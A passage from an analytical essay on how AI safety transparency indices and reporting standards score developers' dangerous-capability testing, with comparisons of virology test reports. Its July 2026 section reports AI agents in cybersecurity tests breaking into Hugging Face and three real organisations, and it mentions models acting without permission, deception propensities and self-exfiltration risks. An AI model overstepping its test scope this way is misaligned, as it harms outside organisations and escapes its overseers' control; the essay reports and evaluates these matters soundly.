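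The developers could fix some of the other gaps by copying one another. All three used versions of the same virology test, created by the nonprofit SecureBio. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its result but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

Missing details can change what a result appears to mean. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was capable enough to be worrying. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

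OpenAI's result on that test shows that even an accurate score can mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. It used a version in which a model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio later recommended a harder version in which the model has to identify all the correct answers, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The single-answer version may have been too easy to reveal the difference. OpenAI wasn't hiding anything, since it had stated which version it used before SecureBio made its recommendation, but its report would still have given readers the wrong impression of how fast the models were improving.

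### What a yes-or-no indicator records for the same reports

The Transparency Index covers the same developers and much the same models. The table compares two of its indicators with the STREAM results.

| Developer and model | Transparency Index: published risk results at release | Transparency Index: outsiders can reproduce them | STREAM criteria met at least partly, best test |
|---|---|---|---|
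| OpenAI, o3 | 1 | 0 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 1 | 0 | 11 of 23 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 of 19 |

The index's indicators cover every kind of risk, while STREAM covers only chemistry and biology, but their results roughly agree: Google's report is the weakest in both. This is some evidence that the index can distinguish thinner reports from fuller ones, although the comparison covers only three reports and Rishi Bommasani worked on both STREAM and the index.

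Every report that passes gets a 1 on the index, no matter how much it leaves out. OpenAI got a 1 even though its report failed to meet 45% of the applicable criteria for its best-documented test and 64% for the long-form questions. IBM also got a 1, with seven scores from one test suite.

The problem is the breadth of the index's criteria more than its yes-or-no scoring. STREAM's criteria are almost yes-or-no too, with one intermediate score, but they are much narrower. For o3's virology result, narrow yes-or-no questions would have shown that OpenAI gave the answer format and a human comparison but left out confidence intervals, a sample question and any result that would have changed its conclusion. A reader could learn much more from those five answers than from a single 1.

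But narrow questions take more work. Reed and colleagues limited themselves to three reports for practical reasons. The Transparency Index's scorers already make 1,300 decisions, and would have to make many more to check every risk test in this much detail.

A developer could also document a test perfectly and earn full marks for disclosure even though the test had become too easy to show how capable the model was. According to the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets, Anthropic acknowledged that the latest models had saturated nearly all of its capture-the-flag tests, in which a model solves hacking puzzles. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of one set on a single attempt each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also saturated a set of professional-level puzzles.

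### Scores for models that companies have replaced

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and the Transparency Index published its score for the model that December. Companies and the index team had agreed in May on which models to score, and the edition took a year to produce. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute was collecting evidence on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but the latest Transparency Index that summer still gave scores for o3 and Claude 4.

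The AI Safety Index comes out about twice a year and is more current, but it still lags behind model releases. Its staff stopped gathering evidence on 3 June 2026 and published the grades in July. In between, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. When the grades appeared, both top-ranked companies had newer models than the ones reviewers had graded.

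Developers don't test and document every model in the same way, so an old score is not a reliable guide to a newer model. Anthropic ran uplift trials on Opus 4.6 but not on Opus 4.7, and Meta documented Muse Spark much more fully than Llama 4. In April 2026, a reader who judged Meta's testing by its Transparency Index score would have been relying on its record with a year-old model.

The index may not grade the most dangerous model. By April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, and the company judged it too consequential to release without firm restrictions. The reviewers graded the less capable Opus 4.7. That is reasonable for an index of public flagship models, but the C+ for Opus 4.7 may not apply to how Anthropic tested Mythos.

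### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published the grades that put OpenAI first for Risk Assessment. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the incident in August in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7 and two other models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

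The grades still have value despite the accident, because they mostly measured other things. The institute's indicator on dangerous capability tests focuses on models that companies release to the public, because companies disclose too little about their internal use of models. None of the six Risk Assessment indicators covers whether a company seals its test environments off from the internet. A company that runs realistic hacking tests also has more opportunities for this kind of accident than one that runs none. Mistral got an F, and the absence of a similar accident there wouldn't show that it tests its models better.

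The grades still deserve some criticism, though, because a C in Risk Assessment means on the institute's written scale that serious harms are "mostly controlled". Readers could fairly take OpenAI's C+ as partial reassurance about harm as well as about tests. The reviewers had also read OpenAI's conclusion that it had no evidence GPT-5.5 had the tendencies or long-range autonomy to cause certain internal risks, such as copying itself out of the company or sabotaging research. The July attack doesn't disprove that conclusion, which covered one model and particular risks. But the attack illustrates how little outsiders may learn from a company's pre-release findings about what its agents will do in a different setting.

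The institute's written advice was more useful here than its letter grade. The institute had urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before staff used a model widely, but the grades did not include this warning.

Anthropic's case is a more direct test of whether published documents are complete, because the reviewers graded Opus 4.7 itself. Anthropic disclosed the breaches eight weeks after the institute stopped gathering evidence, so the reviewers could not have considered them. If Anthropic had not noticed the breaches by June, its documents could have been honest and still left out something that would have mattered to the reviewers.

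The index's next edition may count both incidents, but perhaps under Current Harms instead of Risk Assessment. A company could then lose marks for harm that happened during testing but keep the same grade for its tests.

### Writing for the score

A company's score also depends on how much effort it puts into scoring well. In the Transparency Index, some of that effort produces new information for the public, but a company can also gain points by explaining old tests more clearly, without running new ones.

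Commercial pressure seems to affect how much effort a company puts into disclosure. The four companies in the 2025 index that sell mainly to other businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) averaged 68, more than double the average of about 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it. IBM advertises its models as offering "enterprise-grade trust". If this explanation is right, a high score partly reflects who a company's customers are.

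Five of the largest American developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, scored between 31 and 46. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to aim for high ones. The researchers found no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

A company with an embarrassing test result has more to lose than to gain by publishing it. The Transparency Index awards one point for disclosing risk results, whether they are good or bad, so a company that stays silent loses only that point. Outside the index, a bad result could lead to hostile headlines or help someone sue. Even a company that gave up all five points for risks would lose only 5 out of 100, the same as the gap between Anthropic and Google.

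In the AI Safety Index, reporting results candidly may directly lower a company's grade, because reviewers judge what the results show. xAI reported that Grok 4.1 was more prone to manipulation and deception than its predecessor. In its summary of xAI's Risk Assessment grade, the institute mentions a "regressing" model with "concerning propensities". But reviewers praised Alibaba Cloud for disclosing its model's misaligned tendencies and for responding properly when one of its AI systems acted without permission. So candour doesn't always lower a grade, but a company can't know beforehand how the panel will react.

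One reviewer also worried about "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. A good grade could help a company do this. For example, OpenAI could truthfully advertise that it came first for Risk Assessment without mentioning that its grade was only a C+.

Under new laws, developers that disclose nothing may face consequences more serious than a lower index score. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. New York and Illinois have passed similar requirements. However, a company might meet such a requirement with very little detail, so an index that rewards detail would still be useful.

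### Why disclosure is still worth scoring

The best defence of these indices is that outsiders can't check a developer's tests unless the developer describes them. McCaslin and colleagues argue that detailed reports help governments and other outsiders avoid too much or too little caution. They also compare STREAM with reporting standards in other fields, such as the CONSORT guidelines for clinical trials. Those guidelines help doctors spot badly run trials, though they don't make a drug work.

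The cases of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro support this defence. Outsiders could show that o3 had improved at virology because OpenAI had named the test and the version it used. Reed and colleagues could compare Gemini with human experts because Google DeepMind had published its scores. Outsiders could not have made similar corrections for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral in 2026, because the institute found no dangerous capability tests from them. An index that gave OpenAI no credit for publishing a flawed test would treat it the same as companies that had published nothing.

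Scorers could still give more credit for details that are hard to use as padding, such as a statement, made before testing, of what result would lead the developer to treat the model as dangerous. Making that statement is riskier for a developer than adding another page about its commitment to safety, because the model might then produce that result. OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds" of this kind internally, and Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish theirs. They don't think the thresholds need to be binding, since a company may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. But a company that released a model after it crossed the published threshold would have to explain why.
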